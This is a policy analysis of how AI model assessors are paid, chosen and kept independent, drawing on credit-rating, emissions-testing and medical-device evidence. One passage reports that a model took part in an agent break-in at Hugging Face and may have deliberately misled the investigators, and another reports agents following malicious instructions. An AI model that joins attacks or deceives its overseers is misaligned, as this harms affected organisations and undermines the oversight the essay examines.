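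| Fitch's share of ratings in the industry | How much likelier companies in the riskier, "speculative" grades were to default within three years than "investment-grade" companies |
|---|---|
| Low (13%) | 7.7 times |
| Median | 4.7 times |
| High (31%) | 2.2 times |

An investor would have learned much less from the difference between the two groups where competition was strong. But the size of this effect is uncertain because the data contained fewer than 200 defaults. When Becker and Milbourn allowed for the possibility that defaults were harder to predict in some years and industries, the effect remained but was only weakly significant.

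Becker and Milbourn think the more likely explanation for these results is that competition reduced the profits the established agencies expected from a good reputation, so they put less effort into protecting it. Hidden ratings can't easily explain the results, because Moody's and S&P rate essentially all taxable corporate bonds sold publicly in the United States and publish the rating even if the issuer refuses to pay. An issuer could add a rating from Fitch but couldn't remove the other two.

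If this is right, making developers disclose every report would not be enough. It would stop them from hiding the worst ones, but assessors could still soften their reports to keep a client. The 93.6 percent figure for three visible reports assumes that each assessor looks as hard as it would alone. If competition reduced each assessor's chance of finding the flaw from 60 to 40 percent, three visible reports would reveal it 78.4 percent of the time, which is still better than the 60 percent for one careful report. The advantage disappears only if each assessor's chance falls to about 26 percent.

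Becker and Milbourn tested whether competition caused the decline or Fitch happened to grow in industries where ratings were rising anyway. They found no clear link between Fitch's share and an industry's borrowing or profits. Companies' accounts predicted defaults just as well where Fitch was strong, which suggests that Fitch had not simply entered industries that were hard to judge. Becker and Milbourn also predicted Fitch's growth from its market share in 1995, before most of the expansion, and found a larger effect on ratings. They advise against reading much into the size of that effect because the estimates varied a lot.

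Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, also measured competition by Fitch's market share, but found no relationship between that share and the level of ratings after accounting differently for unobserved differences between industries. If they are right, ratings were higher because of the industries in which Fitch grew, not because of competition from Fitch. So the best-known evidence that competition harms ratings is suggestive but disputed.

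### Garages that test cars for pollution

New York State licenses private garages to test whether cars pollute too much. The owner chooses and pays the garage, and a car that fails needs repairs and another test. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues studied all 28 million computer-based tests of gasoline cars and other light vehicles that 11,423 garages did from 2007 to 2010.

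Bennett and colleagues counted how many other garages stood within 0.2 miles of each one, roughly two city blocks, and found an average of 1.6. Each additional neighbour raised the share of cars that passed by 0.07 percentage points, or 0.09 after adjusting for characteristics such as the neighbourhood and the car's model, age and mileage. Since 93 percent of cars passed, a garage with one more rival nearby passed about one in every 100 cars that it would otherwise have failed.

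To check whether cars are simply cleaner in areas with many garages, Bennett and colleagues looked at 442 garages that test only the vehicles of organisations such as city governments, universities and utilities. These garages don't compete for the public's business, and they did not pass more cars when there were more garages nearby.

The rules differed by model year, which provided another test for cheating. A mechanic can erase the faults stored in a car's computer, but the computer must then complete several self-checks while the car is driven. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 could pass with two self-checks incomplete, and newer cars with only one, so the older cars were easier to pass fraudulently. Competition increased leniency significantly more for the older cars. Cleaner cars or better service can't easily explain this difference, so the study is strong evidence that garages cheated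 to keep customers.

Garages earned little from each test. The state fixed the price at about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere, while servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee cost an estimated $2,200 a year. Owners whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same garage the next year. A garage that passed a car with excessive emissions therefore protected far more income than the test fee.

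Undercover operations at these garages rarely found bribes to individual inspectors, most of whom earned an hourly wage. When inspectors moved to another garage, their pass rates tended to change to match those of their new colleagues. Leniency was apparently the garage's policy more than a personal failing of its staff. An AI assessor could similarly employ honest people and still be lenient if its managers chose narrow questions or accepted a short test.

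Fixed prices did not prevent this, and may have made it worse. New York had both fixed fees and a common standard, the combination that Simmel's example of the English trades suggested for AI. Garages couldn't offer discounts, so a favourable result was one of the few ways they could compete for customers. When they faced competition, new garages were more lenient than established ones, perhaps because they had few customers and no other way to win them. Fixed fees for AI assessors might do little good if developers could still choose the assessor.

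Licensing didn't solve the problem either. The state inspected garages openly and undercover, with almost 7,000 audits in 2010, and then revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. This is closer to the oversight that Hadfield and Clark want for private regulators than anything in AI, but it did not stop garages from competing on leniency. Cheating might have been much more common without the audits, however.

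The number of nearby rivals explains only a small part of the leniency. Six more neighbours would raise the pass rate in New York by about half a percentage point if their effects added up, and Bennett and colleagues found that each further rival mattered less. Earlier studies of an older test, which measured exhaust fumes and was easier to manipulate, estimated that 20 to 50 percent of the cars that should have failed passed fraudulently. Customers of a garage with no neighbours can still drive to another one. The fact that the customer chooses and pays the garage may therefore matter more than the number of garages nearby.

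Bennett and colleagues did not test this directly, because almost all the garages in their data depended on customers who chose them. A field experiment in Gujarat, India, changed how auditors were chosen and paid.

The pressure could be stronger on AI assessors than on garages, because an assessor has only a few clients and would lose a larger share of its income if one left. It could also be weaker, because a developer has to vet a new assessor and set up secure access, while a motorist can switch garages in an afternoon. Ease of switching seems to matter a lot, since competition had little effect on tests of luxury cars, whose owners were much less likely than other owners to change garages when they had alternatives nearby.

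### When competition rewards accuracy

Rating agencies have long argued that their reputation keeps them honest. In 2007 an analyst reported S&P's claim that "reputation is more important than revenues". The collapse of many top-rated complex investment products in 2007 and 2008 doesn't show that reputation never works. A study of the years 1997 to 2002 by Daniel Covitz and Paul Harrison, cited by Becker and Milbourn, found that concern for reputation outweighed conflicts of interest at Moody's and S&P. Fitch was still small in much of the market then, so this finding and Becker and Milbourn's could both be right if reputation works well with two strong agencies and less well with three.

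Competition can also make a bad reputation more damaging. In Johannes Hörner's model of this effect, customers can punish a firm only because they can switch to a competitor. But in AI, officials can punish an assessor only if they have a say in who gets the work. If the developer chooses, it may keep an assessor that officials distrust.

Studies of other kinds of assessors have found benefits from competition. Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk found that it improved the work of equity analysts, who forecast how companies and their shares will perform. Becker and Milbourn point out that these analysts earn their money indirectly from investors, not from the companies they judge, and that their short-term forecasts are soon proved right or wrong. A corporate bond may not fall due for 10 or 20 years, so a careless rating can go unnoticed for much longer. AI assessors are more like rating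 agencies than equity analysts in both respects, at least if they depend on developers for money or access and look for rare dangers.

The number of existing competitors may matter too. Neil Doherty, Anastasia Kartasheva and Richard Phillips studied what happened when S&P began competing to rate insurance companies, a market that a single agency, A.M. Best, had dominated. They found the ratings became more informative, although this conclusion depends on their model of what each rating should have been. Becker and Milbourn studied the growth of a third agency, not the arrival of a second, and concluded that reputation seems to work best at modest levels of competition. Their results are therefore a better argument against having many assessors than for having only one.

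Supporters of competition argue that repeat business gives assessors a reason to be accurate, since one dishonest report could lose them years of future business. This is true if the customers want accuracy. In New York, repeat business had the opposite effect, because motorists wanted their cars to pass inspection and went back to garages that passed them. The same is likely to happen in AI if developers mainly want permission to release their models.

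Some developers with safe models may prefer a strict assessor, however, because customers learn little from the approval of an assessor that passes almost everything. Suppose a bank would pay $5 million more for a model approved by a strict assessor, but only $1 million more for one approved by a lenient assessor. A developer confident in its model would choose the strict assessor, even at a higher fee. Motorists have no such reason to look for a strict garage, because any licensed garage's approval lets them keep driving.

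This works only if buyers know which assessors are strict and care about what those assessors test. A bank would probably care whether a model leaks the bank's data or makes expensive mistakes. But, as Scholl warned, customers may overlook dangers that fall mainly on other people. For such dangers, demand for a strict assessor would have to come from governments, insurers that would bear some of the losses, or developers that want to avoid causing a disaster.

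Competition can distort the judgement of nonprofit assessors too, although it is reasonable to hope that METR and its peers will respond less to this kind of pressure because they have no owners who want a profit. Bennett and colleagues cite an earlier study by one of them, Jason Snyder, of nonprofit liver-transplant centres in the United States. Centres that faced competition exaggerated how ill their patients were, for example by admitting them to intensive care unnecessarily, to move them up the waiting list for a liver. Nonprofit AI evaluators also have something to compete for, because they need access to unreleased models.

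## The commercial interests of AI assessors

METR doesn't charge for its evaluations, so a developer can't punish it for a bad report by withholding a fee. But the developer can stop inviting METR back. CalMatters reports that in autumn 2026 Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies.

An assessor has at least seven interests that can bias its findings, including fees and access. How strong each interest is depends partly on whether developers must use a single assessor or can choose among several.

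| Interest | Findings it rewards | If the law requires one assessor | If several compete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees from the developer | Mild | Weaker, since no client can leave | Stronger |
| Future access | Mild | Weaker, especially if the law guarantees access | Stronger, since the developer can invite someone else |
| Free computing from the developer | Mild | Little change | Little change |
| Other business with the developer | Mild | Weaker if the law forbids such business | Stronger if firms need the extra income |
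| Shares in the developer | Mild | Little change | Little change |
| Hope of a job at the developer | Mild | Stronger, since experts have few other employers | Weaker, since other assessors also hire |
| Income that grows with the amount of auditing | Alarming or inconclusive | Stronger, since one body gets all the extra work | Weaker if clients can leave an alarmist |

### Fees and the 15 percent test

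The larger a client's share of an assessor's income, the more the assessor has to lose by upsetting that client. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audit firms to avoid depending on any single client for a "material" share of revenue. In other fields the limit is typically 10 or 15 percent of a firm's annual fees. Brundage and colleagues don't choose a number for AI, because there are so few frontier developers that auditors might struggle to stay below either limit.

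Suppose six developers pay equal fees. Even a single assessor that served all six would get 16.7 percent of its income from each and fail the 15 percent test. If each assessor had only two of these clients, it would get half its income from each. An assessor paid $3 million by each of its two clients would need $14 million from other sources to meet the 15 percent limit, and $24 million to meet the 10 percent limit.

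The test limits each client's share of an assessor's income. This is too strict on a sole assessor if the law requires all six developers to use it, because none of them can take their 16.7 percent elsewhere. The test is also too lenient, because it ignores the assessor's dependence on the industry as a whole, which provides all of its income. The developers could jointly lobby for lower fees, and an assessor paid per model would lose work if its findings led governments to halt releases.

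Brundage and colleagues also say payment should not depend on the audit's result, but they don't think this rule is enough, because an auditor may still expect a favourable report to bring more work. In January 2026 they called for progress by the end of the year towards payment that doesn't come directly from the assessed company, such as pooled payment.

### The next invitation

An assessor that refuses fees still has most of these interests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that neither Transluce nor its staff accept payment from OpenAI for the six-week assessment. But OpenAI pays for computing and provides devices and a workspace. It also approves each team member and may screen them for security and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the project, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

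When Transluce and OpenAI announced their first assessment, they had not settled the details of the second, so Transluce may have to write its first report while it still needs OpenAI's agreement on the next assessment. METR is in a similar position because its second assessment also awaits an agreement. Staff at both organizations could wonder how a harsh report would affect the negotiations, even if OpenAI never threatened them.

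In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California Assembly member who worked on the state's auditor laws, gives her account of what evaluators have told her about this worry: "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Brundage and colleagues, who include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, also describe an implicit pressure to avoid findings that could lose an assessor its access. This is good evidence that assessors feel the pressure. None of them names a finding that an assessor softened, though outsiders would struggle to discover such a case.

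A developer can reward assessors with better terms as well as with repeat invitations. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI can dictate different terms to each of its four assessors, giving them very different amounts of time and access. The differences may be justified, since the four do different work. But if terms are negotiable each time, an assessor that gets on well with the developer can hope for better ones. Standard terms would give the developer less room to reward assessors in this way.

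Competition makes assessors' fear of being excluded by developers worse. If OpenAI stopped working with METR, it could point to three other assessors, whereas dropping its only assessor would be conspicuous. A legal right of access would protect assessors better than either arrangement, however many there are. The European Union has something close to this for its scientific panel of 60 independent experts. A third of the members can ask the European Commission to demand documents from a developer, according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026).

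Legal access has a drawback, however. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do only the minimum when the law requires an assessment. This can make it harder for assessors to win the support they need inside a company for deeper changes. The company may hand over every file an assessor has a right to see without pointing out which ones matter.

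Assessors can also discourage developers from refusing access. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. Transluce plans a milder approach, publishing what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions.

### Free credits for the Hugging Face investigation

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how a developer can support an assessor without paying it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports the findings.

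The investigation used about $400,000 in free credits that OpenAI provided for its models, according to TNW, citing *TIME*. The investigators used the credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol read the records of about 1,200 agents, which had exchanged more than 70,000 messages.

METR could probably have paid for the credits itself, since $400,000 is less than 1 percent of the $71 million its donors had recently committed. A smaller organisation such as AVERI would have found this harder, because the same bill would have taken about 5 percent of the $7.5 million it had raised when it launched. Free credits therefore matter most to new and small assessors, which a competitive market needs.

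Paying the full price would have solved only part of the problem. A version of GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them. Using a rival company's model would have avoided this risk, but it would have given a competitor OpenAI's confidential records. The investigators could also have run an openly available model on their own computers, but it might have been worse at interpreting the messages.

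METR has acknowledged the conflict of interest. In an earlier disclosure that NPR describes, it said that free computing and its work with unreleased models "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies".

The assessor depended on OpenAI for access, computing and office space, but still published a damaging report. It revealed how large the attack was and how badly the agents had behaved. Wijk and colleagues also state that OpenAI made no redactions important to their conclusions other than those they note. However, the break-in was already public, so OpenAI had less to gain from a mild report than it would have had with an undisclosed problem. A team with months to work and its own tools might also have found more.

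### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An assessor inside a company needs employees who will explain what the records mean and point out what is missing. One of these employees at OpenAI was Tomek Korbak, the main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed him and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. He added that talking to METR was his job and that he believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation, wrote that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside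 safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to it for work and had been unable to get the IT department to disconnect it.

OpenAI denies that it dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR that all three employees had broken its policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement in which the company said that a thorough investigation had found a more serious breach of trust than the three employees had described. The company gave no details, saying that it generally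 keeps employment matters private. It added that it forgives good-faith mistakes, encourages debate about safety and has many researchers who work productively with outside organisations.

The two sides seem to agree that contact with an outside assessor played some part in the dismissals. They disagree about whether the employees broke the rules and whether that was the real reason they were dismissed. Outsiders can't settle this without OpenAI's evidence, which it may have legal reasons to withhold. METR, the organisation best placed to comment on Korbak's conduct towards it, declined to do so. It may have had good reasons, such as confidentiality, but it was also about to sign another agreement with OpenAI.

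The three had written to OpenAI's leaders before they went public. thezvi reproduces their requests in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside assessors, to preserve the ability to monitor its models and to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations.

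Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify pulling back from METR. OpenAI did not end the relationship, and METR was one of the four assessors it announced in November. OpenAI also set rules for conversations with employees, but thezvi reports that all three former employees said the new terms would make it easy for the company to hide things. Balesni added that outside auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in access the week he left, although Altman had already promised them employee-like access.

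An assessor now has to consider whether a critical report might harm the employees who helped with it, and employees may decide it is safer to say little. They would face the same risk talking to METR as to a single national assessor, because their employer is the same. Legal protection would help more than a change of assessor. The expert panel that advised California's governor recommended extending the state's whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees.

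### Selling something else to the same client

Accenture would pass the revenue test easily, because even a large contract with Anthropic would be a small part of its business. But it could still have a conflict of interest, because its Faculty unit evaluates Anthropic's models while another part of the company promotes Anthropic's products to businesses. A harsh evaluation could hurt those sales, just as a New York garage could lose repair work by failing a car. NPR found that neither company addressed this potential conflict in its press release.

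Brundage and colleagues want strict boundaries between audits and other services such as consulting. This rule is hard to combine with a limit on the share of an assessor's revenue that comes from any one client. A specialist that only assesses frontier models has too few clients to stay under the limit. A large consulting firm stays under it with income from other services, but it may sell some of those services to the companies it assesses. An assessor could satisfy both rules by also assessing AI for banks or hospitals that use it, but many of the best specialists in frontier risks would have to build that business first.

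If developers had to use a single assessor, its work would be guaranteed and it could manage without other business, so a law could forbid it from taking any. In a competitive market, the same ban would protect assessors' independence but drive out some of the best-funded firms.

Goodfire's position is harder to classify, since it works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. This looks a lot like contract work to thezvi. He also cites a report by *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire's leaders care about more than a sale. But an assessor with investors could gain far more from a sale to the company it assesses than from any fee, and no test based on annual revenue would detect that incentive.

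### Shares, careers and friendships

An evaluator who owns $1 million of a developer's shares loses $50,000 if a damning report lowers the share price by 5 percent. Someone with $100,000 in a fund that has 3 percent of its money in the developer would lose only $150. Brundage and colleagues therefore want lead auditors to own no shares directly in the company they audit and to disclose indirect conflicts. Other members of the team could keep their shares if they disclosed them.

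The rule is lenient towards the rest of the team because many experts on frontier AI own shares in the developers, and a complete ban could leave too few auditors. Some former employees could not sell their shares quickly, because many of the companies are private. Having one assessor instead of several does not help, because either way the staff would come from the same small group of people.

Brundage and colleagues also propose cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. These are meant to guard against loyalty to a former employer, and presumably also against grudges. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have come into contact with the companies during their careers. If a long wait would exclude too many of them, Brundage and colleagues would let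 recent employees do narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor without such ties. Because the lead auditor could become a front for a subcontractor who does the real work, Brundage and colleagues suggest that lead auditors sign their findings.

An evaluator's possible future job at a developer is harder to regulate than a past one, because the evaluator may hope for an offer that nobody has made. Competition among assessors helps a little, because an evaluator who wants to leave METR could go to Apollo or Transluce instead of a developer, but it helps less if developers pay much more.

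Friendships can bias assessors even when nobody stands to gain money. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre, Constellation, with some AI company employees, and that some people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company staff. It says it now has a conflict-of-interest policy under which it weighs the skills it needs against the risk of bias. That is a reasonable compromise in a field of a few dozen organisations, but METR decides for itself how much bias is acceptable.

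### Who gains from more auditing

Other financial interests can give assessors a reason to exaggerate risks, or at least to avoid clearly calling a model safe. If the law required every frontier developer to commission audits, auditors would gain customers and their investors would benefit. Both would gain more if the audits had to be long, and more still if each one ended with a recommendation for further tests. Nonprofits can have the same interest, since their donors may give more after an alarming report.

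Brundage's co-authors on *Frontier AI Auditing* include people from METR, Apollo and Transluce, as well as employees of UL Solutions, which sells certification, and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance business. All these organisations could get more work if governments followed the paper's advice. Readers should allow for that, as they would if a developer claimed that audits were unnecessary. But it doesn't make the advice wrong, and the paper states that an author's participation doesn't mean the author's employer agrees.

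Brundage and colleagues think insurers are promising candidates to pay for audits, because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. But they don't recommend any payment model yet, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. An insurer could also gain from overstating a risk if that let it charge more. Competition could help limit this, since a developer could switch to a cheaper insurer.

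Even a government can have a financial interest in how much auditing is done. California's expert panel recommended funding CalCompute, a public computing service, with a surcharge on the fees developers pay auditors. The state would license the auditors and collect more money when they charged more. The sums might be too small to influence anyone, but a fixed levy on developers would avoid the problem.

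### The assessors' own rules

The main attempt to write rules for all these conflicts comes from the assessors themselves. Eight organisations, including METR, Transluce, SecureBio and AVERI, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 and published the voluntary AEF-1 standard. According to Brundage and colleagues, AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts, including financial dependence, and prohibits payment that depends on the result. Evaluators who adopt it answer a list of questions about their conflicts and working conditions. Transluce has promised to use the standard in its report on OpenAI.

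Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 leaves large gaps:

- It checks evaluators' current employment but misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers.
- Evaluators must disclose ownership by a competitor of the assessed company, but nothing expressly bars the competitor from controlling them.
- The rules on family, friends and colleagues are weak.
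- Donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.
- The standard can't stop a developer from using future access to influence a current evaluation.

He illustrates the gaps with an invented evaluator who co-founded an AI company, gave his shares to his sister and left to start an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. While the evaluator is assessing the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary.

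The gaps in the rules on jobs and donors seem easy to close. An evaluator could disclose every job, contract and offer from the past two years, and an organisation could publish its large donors' known holdings in AI companies. The problem of future access seems harder to solve, because a standard for evaluators can't oblige a developer to invite them back. Bak-Coleman goes further and calls the evaluations "clearly captured". Gaps in the rules don't establish that, because they don't show that any assessor exploited them. METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in is some evidence against such a sweeping claim.

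On 18 September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum added demands on developers in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter to all frontier AI companies. More than 100 people had signed it by publication, and Jefferson Public Radio later counted more than 200 researchers and evaluators as signatories, including a former OpenAI whistleblower and the head of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI.

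The signatories want evaluators to keep full editorial control and to disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They say frontier developers should not own or govern an embedded evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment or reward should depend on its findings. They also want developers to embed several organisations with different expertise and encourage them to publish their disagreements with each other and with the company. According to Jefferson Public Radio, the signatories want all these groups to have the same access as the company's safety employees.

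The letter doesn't forbid ordinary fees or free computing credits. Its ban on other significant business would be a bigger change, because it would probably exclude Accenture, which Anthropic had just chosen. The ban would also protect the Forum's nonprofit members from a much richer competitor. It is still sensible because the conflict of interest is real, but a neutral public authority would be a better judge of its limits.

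OpenAI's agreement with Transluce two months later met only some of these conditions. Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". OpenAI did bring in several organisations, but they are mainly specialists, so they will have few chances to disagree in public.

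## Several governments and several testing institutes

OpenAI could set terms for METR and Transluce because no law required it to give them access. Most government testers also need the developer's permission. Of the three best-known public bodies, the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the European Union's AI Office, only the AI Office can force a developer to give it access to its models.

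### Three public testers

The UK institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and dropped "safety" from its name in February 2025. CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the US Commerce Department that develops standards but doesn't regulate companies. The Trump administration also removed "safety" from CAISI's name (FedScoop, *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*). The AI Office is part of the European Commission and enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

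| | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power over developers | None | None | Can demand documents, test models, order safety measures and restrict or recall a model |
| Access to models | By agreement, often before release | By agreement, often before release | By law, including access to source code |
| Penalty for a developer that refuses | None | None | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
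| Publication | Decides what to publish, within its agreements with developers | Decides what to publish, within its agreements with developers | Must protect trade secrets, with no general duty to publish evaluations |

A developer with a turnover of €40 billion could face a fine of €1.2 billion for denying the AI Office access. But the Office has had these enforcement powers only since August 2026, and it needs outside help to use them. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance with AI risks. The AI Act mainly covers models that developers put on the European market, so it may not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

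The British and American institutes have less power but have often seen models earlier. In late 2024 they jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In May 2026, according to Hatheway, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to those it had with Anthropic and OpenAI. CAISI concentrates on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so its agreements leave many other harms untested.

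Publicly funded institutes don't always publish their full results. When the UK institute published tests of five models in May 2024, it identified them only by colours, so readers couldn't tell which developer had the weakest safeguards. CAISI named the developer when it tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025, and reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions.

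CAISI's finding may well be right, and other testers can check it because anyone can download DeepSeek's models. But the Commerce Department has also told CAISI to guard American technology against burdensome regulation by foreign governments. That task gives CAISI a reason to make American models look good, even though no developer pays it.

### A network without powers

The UK and US institutes and the AI Office belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The other members are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea (AI Security Institute, 2026). Governments founded the network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They renamed it in December 2025, when the UK became its coordinator (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and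 evaluations driven forward*).

The members have carried out three joint testing exercises, mainly to learn how to test. In the first, in November 2024, they tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on two software platforms, Singapore's Moonshot and Britain's Inspect. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes reports that members recorded settings such as the maximum length of an answer and discussed how differences in method affected the results. Such a setting can change a score even if the model and the questions stay the same. If a model needs 800 words to work out an answer, an institute that cuts it off after 500 may mark it wrong while another marks it right.

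The second exercise, in February 2025, examined whether models follow safety rules in different languages. Members tested two models in ten languages, including English, Kiswahili and Telugu, with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The strength of the safeguards varied by language and type of harm. Human reviewers sometimes disagreed with the AI model that graded the answers, so an institute that relied on automatic grading could have reached a different result from one that used people. A single tester may lack people who can judge an answer in Telugu, which is a good reason to have institutes in several countries.

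The third exercise, in July 2025, covered AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with software tools. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) lists leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks as the risks that members studied. The members were more interested in problems with the tests than in how the models scored. The exercises therefore reveal little about how far two institutes would disagree if each independently tested an unreleased frontier model.

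The United States helped lead the first exercise. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) does not list it as a participant in the second, and the AI Security Institute does not list it for the third. The other members continued the exercises, although most of the leading developers are American and the United States remained a member.

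The network can't require developers to provide models, and it can't require members to test them, publish the results or act on them. The AI Office can't lend its legal powers to Kenya or Japan. If members agree on a testing method, each still has to persuade its own government to use it.

In 2026, nearly 30 countries supported a joint statement calling for independent evaluation, according to the Finnish foreign ministry, which Jefferson Public Radio cites. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, suggested that mid-sized countries could join California and use their combined economic influence to persuade the largest developers to follow the statement's guidelines.

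Governments acting together could have more influence, since a developer could give up its customers in Finland more easily than those in 30 countries. But a joint statement doesn't establish inspections or penalties, and governments would have to be willing to deny their own citizens and businesses a popular model. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, quoted in the same report, expects an international framework to be very hard to create until the United States has a domestic one.

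### The costs of overlap

Each additional authority can ask for its own tests. If three governments each need 20 business days with a new model, testing it one after another takes 12 weeks. They could test at the same time and finish in four, but the developer would have to support three teams at once. Governments would also compete for the few people who can do the testing.

Authorities can also disagree about which models and companies to cover. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The proposed US FRONTIER Act sets its threshold at 10²⁶, ten times as high. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore exceed only the European threshold. Its developer could comply with both laws by following the stricter one, so this difference causes more confusion than conflict. It would be harder to comply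 if two authorities demanded incompatible tests or security arrangements.

A developer may respond by choosing the easiest venue. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold from the EU a new model that could process images, because it found European regulation unpredictable. Where testing is voluntary, a developer can choose which government sees an unreleased model. It can give CAISI early access and decline another institute's request, perhaps for a good security reason.

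### Protection from one government's politics

The main benefit of having several public testers is that one government can't shut them all down. If a new US administration closed CAISI, the UK institute would keep its staff, methods and records. Another institute could also repeat a test whose result seemed to suit the government that published it.

This protection is weaker than one might expect from the number of institutes, because British testers can't test an unreleased American model if the US government stops the developer from giving them access. In June 2026 President Trump told Anthropic to block foreign nationals from accessing its advanced models, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. G7 leaders then discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models.

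The AI Office has a stronger position because it can demand access to any general-purpose model on the European market, though a developer would still be caught between American orders and European law. Other institutes could prepare by testing models that anyone can download and by arranging access that doesn't depend on CAISI's cooperation. However, ten institutes may still need the American government's permission to test unreleased American models.

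### When one government accepts another's test

Mutual recognition would spare developers some repeated tests, but two governments first have to agree on what an assessment must establish. Each then needs evidence that the other supervises its assessors properly, a way to learn quickly about failures, and the right to stop accepting the other's results.

This can take a long time even where the tests are well established. In 1998 the EU and the United States agreed to rely on each other's inspections of medicine factories, but the arrangement did not work fully for two decades. From 2014 officials from each side observed the other's inspectors at work. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then assessed each EU country's inspectorate and accepted the last of them in 2019. Each side still decides for itself which medicines to approve.

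AI institutes could similarly accept each other's test results but still decide for themselves what to allow. They would need to be sure that the results apply to the version sold in their own country, including its safeguards. They would also have to update their agreement often, since a test of last year's models may be useless for this year's. The EU's AI Act already allows assessors from countries that have a suitable agreement with the EU to certify some "high-risk" systems, such as certain facial-recognition tools. For the most capable general-purpose models, it relies on the AI Office instead.

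If countries recognize each other's test results, the weakest authority can become the most important one. Suppose the institutes in three countries have independent chances of 80, 60 and 30 percent of finding a dangerous flaw.

| Arrangement | Chance that the flaw comes to light |
|---|---|
| All three test the model and share their findings | 94.4% |
| One of the three tests it, chosen by lot | 56.7% |
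| The developer chooses one, and the other countries accept the result | 30%, if it chooses the weakest |

If the weakest institute improved its chance from 30 to 70 percent, the most lenient institute a developer could choose would be the one with a 60 percent chance. Protection in all three countries would double, even though the other two institutes had not changed. Countries that recognise each other's tests therefore have good reason to help, inspect or exclude the weakest tester.

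### Breast implants and European certificates

The EU has regulated medical devices this way since the 1990s. A manufacturer of a higher-risk device needs a certificate from a notified body, usually a private company that a national authority has designated to assess devices. The manufacturer pays the notified body and can choose one in any EU country, and the certificate is valid in all of them.

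Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, used this system to sell breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone. About 300,000 women worldwide received them. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified PIP's quality system. It visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before inspectors arrived. TÜV Rheinland never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined. French officials discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported that unusually many implants had ruptured.

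The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2017 that the old rules did not generally require notified bodies to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but did require them to act if they saw signs that a device might not comply. A French appeals court nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

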